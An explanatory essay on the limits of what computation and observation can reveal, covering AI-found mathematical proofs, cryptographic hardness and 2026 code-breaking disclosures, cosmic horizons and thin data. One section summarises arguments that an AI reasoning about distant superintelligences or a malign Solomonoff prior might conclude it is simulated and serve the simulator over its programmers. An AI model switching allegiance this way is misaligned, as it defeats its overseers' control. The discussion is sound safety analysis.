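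In 2026 AI systems nevertheless proved many conjectures that mathematicians had expected to stay open for decades. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, with the results fully formulated in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses several more from OpenAI's October release.

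| Question | Answer | Lean proof by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, must the set contain evenly spaced sequences of every length? | Yes | Yes |
| Are five colours enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ? | No | Yes |
| Do n points in a space of d dimensions (three or more) always have at least about n^(2/d) different distances between them? | Yes | No |
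| Can a program decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions? | No | No |

The second result shows how a proof can avoid a search. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with a graph of 1,581 points, which others later reduced to 509. OpenAI's model proved that any colouring with five colours would lead to another that is regular enough to analyse with the theory of areas, and then that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch had at first assumed that the model searched for a larger graph.

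Exhaustive search could not have produced proofs millions of lines long, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even checking a long proof takes some effort. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, but the check succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

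The October release was also uneven. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 claimed proofs in 722 papers. OpenAI soon withdrew three of them because of a misplaced minus sign. About 42 percent of the papers came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement before counting a conjecture as proved. As an example of a small slip, Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets all three numbers be zero.

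None of this makes proof search easy in the worst case. The published proofs are a selection of successes. When OpenAI presented an earlier batch of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. There are also short proofs that no present system can find. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, either prime is a paragraph-length proof that the product has a 300-digit factor, but nobody knows how to find one from the product in a reasonable time.

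The successes suggest that the theorems mathematicians care about are not typical of the worst case. People tend to conjecture what they have some reason to believe, and the reason is often a clue to the proof. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) accepts that AI mostly combines known ideas. Gasarch doubts, however, that ten years of failure on a problem would show that known ideas can't solve it, because AI may never try every connection between different parts of mathematics.

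### What would still need P = NP

In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes more broadly that "we are running out of examples" of real problems that need P = NP. "Optiland" is Fortnow's name for a world with most of the benefits of P = NP in which secret codes still work. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs, but less than five years later AI was finding the proofs itself. Fortnow asks what a fast algorithm could do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do, and predicts that the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat clause learning in practice.

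One answer to Fortnow's question is certainty that something does not exist. Today's methods can find a good circuit design but can seldom show that no smaller circuit would do the same job. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems could do both. For an open problem in mathematics, such as whether the Turing machine Antihydra runs forever, it would either find a proof of up to a billion symbols or show that the chosen axioms allow none that short. When an AI system fails to find a proof, one of that length may or may not exist.

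Medicine might provide another answer. In a different post, from 2026, Fortnow included cures for diseases in his list of what a fast algorithm would bring. But if drug discovery is slow mainly because experiments are slow and data are scarce, faster search would help less than his list implies, and the example would not count against the Optiland claim.

The strongest evidence against the claim would be a valuable task for which the best existing methods give answers far worse than the best possible one. Lower bounds rule this out for travelling-salesman tours, because they show that the best known tours are almost as short as possible. Many other problems have no lower bound nearly as tight, so an engineer whose chip layout is 30 percent larger than necessary may never find out.

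## Secret codes as a test of computational limits

Easy solutions to hard problems would help people who plan deliveries or design chips, but secret codes need some problems to stay hard. An eavesdropper who records an encrypted message usually has all the information needed to read it but can't do the necessary computation. Banks, governments and messaging apps assume every day that no opponent can do it, which makes cryptography the clearest practical case of a computational limit.

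### Hard for almost every key

A secret code needs average-case hardness, meaning that breaking it is hard for almost every key that users choose at random. NP-hardness is not enough, because it concerns only the worst case. Suppose that breaking a code took a billion years for one key in a thousand and one second for the rest. The problem would be hard in the worst case, yet an eavesdropper could read the messages of 99.9 percent of users.

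Nearly all modern cryptography needs at least a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

1. Some program computes f(x) from x in polynomial time.
2. If someone picks an n-bit x at random and reveals only f(x), every polynomial-time program almost always fails to find an input that gives this output. Its chance of success shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n^2 or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

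Multiplying two large random primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Anyone can quickly check a proposed input by computing the function, so if P = NP, a fast program could reverse every function that is easy to compute.

In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) stresses that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for codes based on hard problems, and refers to five possible worlds Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995.

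| World | What is true in it | Who can use codes based on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Nobody |
| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but they hardly ever turn up | Nobody |
| Pessiland | Random cases are hard, but there are no one-way functions | Nobody |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | People who already share a key |
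| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Strangers too |

Pessiland is possible because the owner of a code must be able to produce a hard problem together with its answer, and hard problems could exist without any way to do this. A random 3-SAT formula, for example, can be hard to solve, but the person who generated it doesn't know the solution either. Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania, but a proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only one of the five worlds.

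### A code no computer can break

The one-time pad is a kind of encryption that needs no hard problem. The sender counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on, then adds each letter of the message to the matching letter of a random key, going back to A after Z. If the message is YES and the key is KFT, the result is IJL.

The key KFT turns IJL back into YES, but the key VJN turns it into NAY. Exactly one key turns IJL into any given three-letter text. All 17,576 keys are equally likely, so an eavesdropper learns only the length of the message. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this secrecy holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The eavesdropper is limited by missing information, as with the coin tossed in a sealed room.

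The key must be random, secret and as long as the message, and the sender must never use it again. If two messages share a key, subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and exposes the difference between the messages. Shannon also proved that any code with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte of text this way must first exchange a gigabyte of key, so hardly anyone uses the method.

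### A short key and a vast search

Symmetric ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypt any amount of data with one short key, which the sender and receiver share. A page of encrypted text then contains enough evidence to identify the key, because only one of the 2^256 possible 256-bit keys is likely to turn it into sensible English. An opponent who tried them all could recognize the right one.

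Energy rules that out. Suppose that testing a key erased just one bit, at the Landauer limit for room temperature. Testing every key would take

1.16 × 10^77 keys × 2.87 × 10^-21 joules = 3.3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun would need 2.8 × 10^22 years to give off that much energy, about two trillion times the present age of the universe. A reversible computer could avoid using most of this energy, but it would still need time. If the entire mass of the Earth computed at Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter and tested one key per operation, the search would take about 60,000 years. Grover's algorithm would cut the search to roughly 2^128 sequential quantum steps, which would take more than 10^21 years at a billion steps a second.

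The argument is weaker for 128-bit keys. The same calculation gives about 10^18 joules, the yearly output of about thirty large power stations. Physics alone would permit that search, but real chips use far too much energy, well above the Landauer limit, to carry it out.

These figures apply only to trying keys one by one. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, and a large enough one would help an attacker more than any hardware. A shortcut as large as the one PPSZ provides for 3-SAT would leave about 2^99 steps for a 256-bit key, only about twenty times as many as a million H100 chips could perform in a year. Cryptographers trust AES because they have found no shortcut that large since the US government adopted it in 2001.

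### Factoring and RSA

Symmetric ciphers only work for people who already share a key. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly, because each person publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another private for decrypting. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, uses prime numbers to generate these keys.

Suppose the owner picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, someone computes 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the private exponent, 7. The published product commonly has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from it.

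RSA fails if factoring is easy, and the evidence that factoring is hard is weaker than the evidence that NP-hard problems are hard. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, so factoring might be easy, and RSA insecure, even if P ≠ NP.

A large quantum computer would break RSA. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 10 by 33 leaves the remainders 10, 1, 10, 1 and so on, which repeat every two steps. The remainder of 10^2 is 1, so 10^2 − 1, or 99, is a multiple of 33. 99 is also (10 − 1) × (10 + 1), or 9 × 11. 9 shares the factor 3 with 33, and 11 is itself a factor of 33. For a 617-digit number, the pattern can be far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold many powers in superposition and make their amplitudes cancel except where they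 reveal the pattern's length. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to break the RSA keys in use.

Ordinary computers also benefit from the structure of the problem. The fastest known general method, the number field sieve, factors a number N in roughly e^(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps, which grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of digits. This is why RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys. The table uses the formula to compare the work for numbers of different sizes. The ratios are rough because the formula leaves out factors that matter for numbers this small.

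| Size of number | Work relative to 829 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | Record from 2020 |
| 862 bits (RSA-260) | 2.6 | Factored 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits (RSA-896) | 7 | Factored 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | Older keys |
| 2,048 bits | 2 × 10^11 | Common today |

RSA-260 and RSA-896 are numbers that RSA Laboratories published as a public factoring challenge. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260 with the company's coding agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations that own data centres full of such chips. This fits the table, since factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times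 as much work as factoring RSA-896.

These records came from better engineering, not a new factoring algorithm. By the formula, a 2,048-bit key still takes about 35 billion times as much work to factor as RSA-896. Only a better algorithm or a quantum computer could plausibly close that gap.

### Weakened in theory: the lattice standards

The US standards agency NIST has approved methods for post-quantum cryptography, which is public-key cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them amounts to finding particular grid points from a description of the grid that makes those points hard to find. Their grids have extra algebraic structure, which makes the methods more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice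 cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the grid like any other.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time for large enough n. But the standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components, which makes the new attack much slower.

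The attack is useless in practice. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, whereas Lloyd's limit on what the whole observable universe could have performed so far is about 2^399. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still out of reach. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon, though nobody yet knows whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the less efficient systems whose grids have no special structure.

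### What the December statements disclosed

Two days later, the NSA, which breaks codes and protects secrets for the US government, said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, also signed by Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supported moving to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Agencies in Britain and Australia made similar calls, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

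Some early coverage, such as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), connected the warning with the lattice papers, even though it told people to adopt the standards that those papers had called into question. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI corrected this in a statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch would not remove them. They are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

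It is unclear from these statements which algorithms are affected or how much easier an attack has become. A weakness could be anything from a modest reduction in the work an attack requires to a practical break. The affected algorithms are probably older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, but this is an inference from the fact that the post-quantum standards replace them. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. This suggests that they take the findings seriously, but it doesn't show how close an attack is.

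On 27 November Aaronson had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any deployed system. He had also heard "endless rumors" of more dangerous breaks but had no firm information about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, relays a remark by Cloudflare's chief executive that there are worse things than cracking 2,048-bit RSA. No company or agency had announced such a crack by 6 December.

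Users have reason to hurry even if no attack is practical yet. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026) quotes a separate NSA release warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A medical record that must stay private for 40 years needs a code that will resist the algorithms of the 2060s. Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies to complete the change from 2035 to 2030.

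More intelligence cannot defeat a properly used one-time pad or make it feasible to try 2^256 keys. But it can find structure that people have missed, and public-key codes need structure to work. The disclosures of 2026 are the first strong evidence that AI systems find such structure in codes that human experts had studied for years. CIRG therefore recommends standardizing public-key codes based on several different kinds of mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken code quickly.

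### Going round the mathematics

An attacker may not need to solve the hard problem behind a code. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM figures that attribute most data breaches to human error. Encryption protects a message in transit between two devices, but the devices have to show it in readable form, so someone who controls one of them can read the message whatever the code. Even a one-time pad doesn't protect a message if a clerk gives the attacker the key.

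Faulty software can also shrink the search. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values only if the program that chooses it is truly unpredictable. If a bug left only 2^40 possible keys, a desktop computer that needed a thousand operations per test could try them all in about three hours, even though the cipher's mathematics would still be sound.

Replacing a code creates new opportunities for such mistakes. Ryan advises organizations that already use the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because an error made in a hurried switch is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is.

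## What distance hides

No signal travels faster than light, so a mind has evidence only about events whose light, or some slower signal, has had time to reach it. More computing power cannot make up for the missing evidence, just as it cannot help an eavesdropper read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, where the encrypted text contains too little evidence of the original.

### Light cones

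An event is a single place at a single time, such as the toss of a coin. Physicists plot events on a diagram with distance running across and time running upwards, so light moves one light year across for each year upwards. The light rays that reach an event from all directions mark the edge of its past light cone, which contains everything that could have affected it. The light rays that leave it mark the edge of its future light cone, which contains everything it can affect. If space were not expanding, an event ten light years away would be in our past light cone only if it happened at least ten years ago. One that happened four years ago would enter the cone in six years.

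Greater intelligence cannot enlarge a machine's past light cone. Two possible histories of the universe could be identical throughout that cone and differ only in how a coin landed outside it. Everything about the machine results from events inside the cone, so it would be in the same state in both histories and give the same answer about the coin, which would be wrong in one of them. This argument applies to any machine, and its only assumption about physics is that nothing travels faster than light.

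An observer can sometimes learn about a distant object without receiving a signal from it, if the object shares a past with something nearby. If someone packs a pair of gloves in separate boxes and a traveller takes one box to another star, whoever opens the box left on Earth knows at once which glove the traveller has. Entangled quantum particles can be correlated in ways that gloves cannot, but they cannot be used to send messages either. Distance hides a fact only if nothing in the observer's past light cone determines it or gives evidence about it.

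### Five sizes of universe

Space is expanding, so the distance to a far galaxy grows while its light is on the way. The philosopher Toby Ord deals with this by measuring every distance as it is today. As Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains, the calculation needs only the scale factor a(t), the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to now. In a short time dt, light crosses a distance c dt, which corresponds to c dt/a(t) on today's scale. Adding up these pieces gives the total distance that light covers:

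distance = ∫ c dt / a(t)

Light that has travelled since the Big Bang started from a point that is now 46.4 billion light years away, although the universe is only 13.8 billion years old, because space expanded along the way. When the universe was 100 million years old, distances were 3.3 percent of their present size, so each light year that light crossed then has since grown to about 30.

Even with infinite time, light that sets out now will cover only 16.5 billion light years of today's map. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills space, makes the expansion accelerate, and distances eventually double every 12 billion years. Light then covers half as much of today's map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total is finite. If distances already doubled at that rate, the total would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light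 years. They are currently growing by a somewhat larger percentage each year, which lowers the total to 16.5 billion.

| Region | Present radius (billion light years) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip region | 8.2 | Places that a signal sent now could reach and return from |
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | Places that a signal sent now could ever reach |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | Places from which light has had time to arrive |
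| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Places that an observer who stayed here forever could see |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Places that some traveller leaving now could ever see |

The edge of the affectable universe is also the cosmic event horizon. Light takes equally long in either direction, so if a signal sent from here today can never reach a galaxy, light that leaves the galaxy today can never reach us. The observable universe is larger because it depends on light that set out early, when distances were short. It contains about 400 billion galaxies, but only about 20 billion are still within reach. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) makes the same comparison in terms of time. On a clock that measures how far light can travel, almost three-quarters of the universe's span has passed, a stage the paper calls "late middle-age".

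Some galaxies are visible from Earth even though their later history never will be. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond the event horizon, so nobody here will ever see them as they are today. For a galaxy now about 31 billion light years away, even an observer who waited forever would see only the first 4.1 billion years of its history, and would never see a civilisation that arose there later.

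*A Thousand Problems in Cosmology* (2013) includes the question of whether observers whose horizons overlap could extend each other's view without limit by passing news along a chain. They could not, because a message travels no faster than light. By the time it arrives, light from everything the sender had seen could have arrived directly. A relay can still preserve details that would have become too faint to make out. An explorer could travel to see parts of the universe that are invisible from here, but could never report back from more than 8.2 billion light years away.

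### If dark energy is changing

Ord's figures assume that the density of dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and a constant density means that w is −1. If w stayed at a higher value while dark energy dominated, distances would grow in proportion to t^(2/(3(1+w))). The integral over the infinite future is finite only if this exponent is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3. With w fixed at −0.9, the event horizon would be about 19 billion light years away. With w above −1/3, the expansion would slow down and there would be no event horizon. *The expanding universe* (2017) covers the case without dark energy, in which an observer who waits long enough can see objects at any distance.

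In March 2025, the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, presented evidence that dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced". The team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

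The evidence has weakened since then. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that a recalibration of one set of supernovae, the exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distance, lowered the preference for changing dark energy from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. Chance alone would produce a 3.2-sigma result about once in 700 tries, and physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) finds 2.7 sigma from galaxies and the cosmic background radiation, and 3.2 with supernovae added. With data from the South Pole Telescope, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds 2.5 to 3.3 sigma, depending on the choice of supernovae. The preference falls below 2 sigma in *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026), which assumes that gas in the early universe scattered more of the background radiation than most estimates allow. But Lea (2026)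 reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to changing dark energy.

The acceleration itself looks more secure. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that the expansion is not accelerating, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm. But acceleration today doesn't guarantee an event horizon, because the horizon depends on the whole future of the expansion. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits the data with a model in which dark energy eventually settles at a constant level. The model gives a 93.8 percent probability that this level is negative, in which case the universe would stop expanding and collapse. The version that best fits the data does not collapse, however, which suggests that the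 probability depends a good deal on the model's assumptions.

A change in dark energy could therefore move or remove the event horizon. It would hardly affect the size of the observable universe, which depends on past expansion. It also wouldn't weaken the light-cone argument, because a mind would have to wait for each signal to arrive even in a universe with no event horizon.

### Evidence that disappears

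The radius of the observable universe grows by about one light year every year, which brings roughly 25 more galaxies into range. But expansion stretches and dims the light from distant galaxies. Our galaxy belongs to the Local Group, a set of 55 galaxies held together by gravity. In about two trillion years, even gamma rays from outside the group will have wavelengths longer than the width of the eventually observable universe, so no instrument could detect them. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by Krauss and Starkman, therefore predicts that "the boundaries of empirical knowledge will continue to decrease with time".

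In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) ask what astronomers would conclude if they began their work in that distant future. Those astronomers would have none of the three kinds of evidence on which the Big Bang theory depends.

- **Receding galaxies.** Within about 100 billion years, every galaxy outside the Local Group will have crossed the event horizon, and its light will then fade from view. The Local Group will have merged into a single galaxy, which does not expand.
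- **Background radiation.** When the universe is 100 billion years old, this remnant of the Big Bang will have a typical wavelength of about a metre and a trillionth of its present intensity. Before the universe reaches 50 times its present age, the wavelength will exceed 300 kilometres, and the thin gas between the stars will keep the radiation out of the galaxy.
- **Light elements.** The Big Bang left ordinary matter about 25 percent helium by mass, with a trace of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Stars may eventually raise the helium to 60 percent and destroy most of the deuterium. The distant gas clouds in which astronomers now measure deuterium will be out of sight.

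These astronomers could not infer from Einstein's theory of gravity that the universe is expanding. To derive expansion or contraction from the theory, they would have to assume that matter is spread evenly through space, but they would see one galaxy surrounded by emptiness. They could estimate the galaxy's age from its stars, but they would probably conclude that the universe was static, as astronomers believed around 1900.

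Krauss and Scherrer also claim that no observation or experiment could reveal the expansion. That is too strong, because an astronomer could track a probe, or a star ejected from the galaxy, over several million light years. Beyond roughly that distance, dark energy's repulsion exceeds the galaxy's gravity, so the object would start to speed up. The tracking would take at least several million years, and it would reveal dark energy but not the hot Big Bang. Old records would be much more useful, since a civilisation that had preserved today's observations would still know about the Big Bang. The argument therefore applies to minds that start late and inherit no such records.

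Some evidence about the universe may have vanished before anyone could collect it, which would make us latecomers of this kind too. Evidence can also be slow to appear. Krauss and Scherrer point out that astronomers living when the universe was a tenth of its present age could not have detected the effect of dark energy on its expansion.

### Inference beyond the horizon

A mind can know more about the distant universe than light cones alone suggest, because it can infer general facts about places it has never observed. Few astronomers doubt that galaxies exist beyond the observable universe, and most would expect them to contain stars much like ours. This inference has three premises.

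1. The laws of physics are the same there as here.
2. On average, matter there is arranged as it is here.
3. The region we can see is large enough to show what the average is.

The evidence for the first premise is that atoms in galaxies on opposite sides of the sky, now some 60 billion light years apart, emit and absorb light in the same patterns. These observations cover only the region we can see. In some versions of inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely rapidly at the start, very distant regions have different particles or forces. Ellis and Uzan (2016), in *Causal structures in inflation*, conclude that horizons largely prevent anyone from proving by observation whether such regions exist.

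*Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* says we can get "no reliable information whatever" about what lies beyond the horizon. That is correct about observation but too pessimistic about inference, at least for regions just outside. The horizon is only the distance from which light has had time to reach us. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) observes that a universe ending exactly there would put us, suspiciously, at its centre. The horizon also keeps moving outwards, so a prediction about the next few billion light years is testable in principle. A prediction about anything beyond 79.4 billion light years is not, and the inference gets weaker with distance.

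Surveys support the second premise by showing that matter is spread fairly evenly over distances of more than about 300 million light years. The premise would fail if space wrapped around on itself over a distance shorter than the horizon, because there would then be no hidden matter to make inferences about. We could also see our own galaxy at an earlier age by looking far enough. Astronomers have searched for the repeated patterns this would produce and found none.

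Cosmic variance, the uncertainty that comes from having only one observable universe to measure, limits the third premise. Cosmologists compare the temperature of the background radiation across the sky at different angular scales, numbered by ℓ, where a larger ℓ means a finer scale. Each scale provides 2ℓ + 1 independent numbers, and the uncertainty in the typical strength of the variations is a fraction √(2/(2ℓ + 1)) of its value. At ℓ = 1000, about a fifth of a degree, there are 2,001 numbers and the uncertainty is 3 percent. At ℓ = 2, about 90 degrees, there are only five numbers and the uncertainty is 63 percent. Even a perfect telescope and perfect analysis could not reduce it, because the sky provides no more numbers at that scale. If the pattern at the largest scales looks odd, nobody can tell whether the cause is a law of nature or chance.

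Even if all three premises are true, they imply little about particular facts. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin on a planet 120 billion light years away. Its light will never reach us or any traveller we send. Ord's figures also imply that nothing since the Big Bang, apart from a possible earlier period of inflation, can have affected both that planet and us, so there is no equivalent of the matching gloves. Perfect knowledge of physics doesn't help either, because the result depends on exactly how the coin left the hand. Even a superintelligence could do no better than give heads a 50 percent chance. But if the inhabitants toss a trillion fair coins, it could predict that the share of heads will very probably lie between 49.9999 and 50.0001 percent.

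### Predicting minds that nobody can observe

Other minds are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends partly on reasoning that anyone can repeat. If the universe is large enough and life has some chance of arising on each suitable planet, there are minds beyond our horizon. Any competent mathematician among them who asks whether the square root of 2 is a fraction will almost certainly conclude that it is not. Some writers argue that a powerful reasoner could predict much more, including what distant superintelligences would choose to do.

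The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such predictions could endanger the AI that makes them. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano and an earlier suggestion by Rolf Nelson. It sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. An AI on Earth looks for the most probable cause of its experiences.
2. It considers that a distant superintelligence might want to influence what happens here, and might therefore simulate millions of AIs that cannot tell themselves apart from this one.
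3. If the copies outnumber the original, the AI concludes that it is probably a copy.
4. It then believes that the simulator controls its surroundings. If it is designed to serve whoever causes its inputs, it may start to serve the simulator instead of its programmers.

The damage comes from the AI's own model of the distant mind, without any signal crossing the horizon. The argument assumes that the AI reasons about the causes of its experiences in this way and that its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. It also assumes that the AI expects distant minds to care about events here and to take the AI's predictions about them into account.

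A related argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that gives shorter programs more weight and that no real machine can carry out exactly. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also credits this argument to Christiano. One program that fits the data might simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves, and take its predictions from some spot there. If the inhabitants worked out that a predictor was reading that spot, they could write accurate data on it until an important moment, then write whatever served their purposes. This program would compete with one that simulates our universe and picks out the predictor's own sensors. If the inhabitants chose a spot that is easy to describe, the program simulating them might be shorter and so get more weight. These beings need not exist anywhere in our space, since the predictor considers every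 possible program.

Neither argument overcomes the limit set by the light cone. If a distant mind had chosen differently because of some accident in its history, the reasoner's prediction would have been the same. By modelling, the reasoner can work out what kinds of mind are likely and what most of them would do, but not what any particular one did. Minds with opposite aims would also shift the prediction in opposite directions, so the reasoner would need to know how common each kind is.

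Reasoners are also limited by computation, because predicting a superintelligence in detail would normally take at least as much computation as the superintelligence uses. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* presents a dispute over whether minds inside the universes a Solomonoff predictor simulates could understand the predictor well enough to control it with less computation than the predictor itself needs. One side doubts that they could, and the other replies that algorithms for the same task often differ enormously in efficiency.

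The two Arbital pages include unsigned objections, and those on the page about simulation appear to be Christiano's. One is that an AI that was 99.999 percent sure it was in a simulation would make thousands of wrong predictions, and should learn after the hundredth that it is not in one. Yudkowsky answers that the belief might not be wrong. Simulating an early AI would take little of a superintelligence's resources, so the copies might really exist, and a method that removes only false beliefs would leave this one in place. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that distant minds run many of these simulations, and nobody has any evidence that they do.

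Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing early AI systems not to think about such minds at all, since no known task requires it. The objector thinks it is futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering what humans can easily imagine, and expects more ordinary safeguards to be enough.

### Old news from nearby

Delay matters at much shorter distances too. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth from Mars and 4.2 years from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun. If an AI system there made a serious mistake, its supervisors on Earth would learn of it 4.2 years later, and their correction would arrive 8.5 years after the mistake. They would therefore have to decide in advance how the system should behave.

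General knowledge can partly make up for missing observations. Astronomers expect the giant star Betelgeuse, very roughly 600 light years away, to explode within about 100,000 years. If it exploded 300 years ago, no mind on Earth can find out for about another 300 years. A superintelligence with a better theory of stars could narrow the range of likely dates, but it would still have to wait for the light to learn whether the star had exploded.

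The delay would be most serious if something were approaching us at nearly the speed of light. Ord considers a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a fixed fraction f of the speed of light. If it starts D light years away, we first see it after D years, when it has covered a fraction f of the distance to us. It arrives D(1/f − 1) years later. If it started 1,000 light years away, we would have 1,000 years' warning at half the speed of light, 111 years at 90 percent and ten years at 99 percent. We would have no warning at all if the civilisation did nothing visible in each place until it was too late for the light to warn anyone.

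## Thin data and chaotic systems

An observer can also lack evidence about nearby things. Sometimes the data are too thin to tell the possible answers apart. In a chaotic system, even good data soon become useless for forecasting because small errors in them grow quickly.

### Evidence in bits

Suppose someone hides a ring in one of eight boxes, numbered 0 to 7, and each box is equally likely. A truthful answer to "Is the number above 3?" halves the possibilities. Three such answers are enough to find the ring, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

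Two yes-or-no answers are not enough, however clever the guesser is. They can come out in only four ways, and any rule for guessing picks one box for each. The rule can therefore pick at most four different boxes, and the ring is in one of those at most half of the time. In general, n bits of data can single out at most one of 2^n equally likely hypotheses. With N hypotheses, the chance of a correct guess is at most 2^n/N.

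A bit of data often provides less than one bit of evidence. Suppose a ring is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and the question is "Is the ring in box 5?" A yes locates the ring but is unlikely, and a no eliminates only one box. On average, the answer provides 0.54 bits of evidence.

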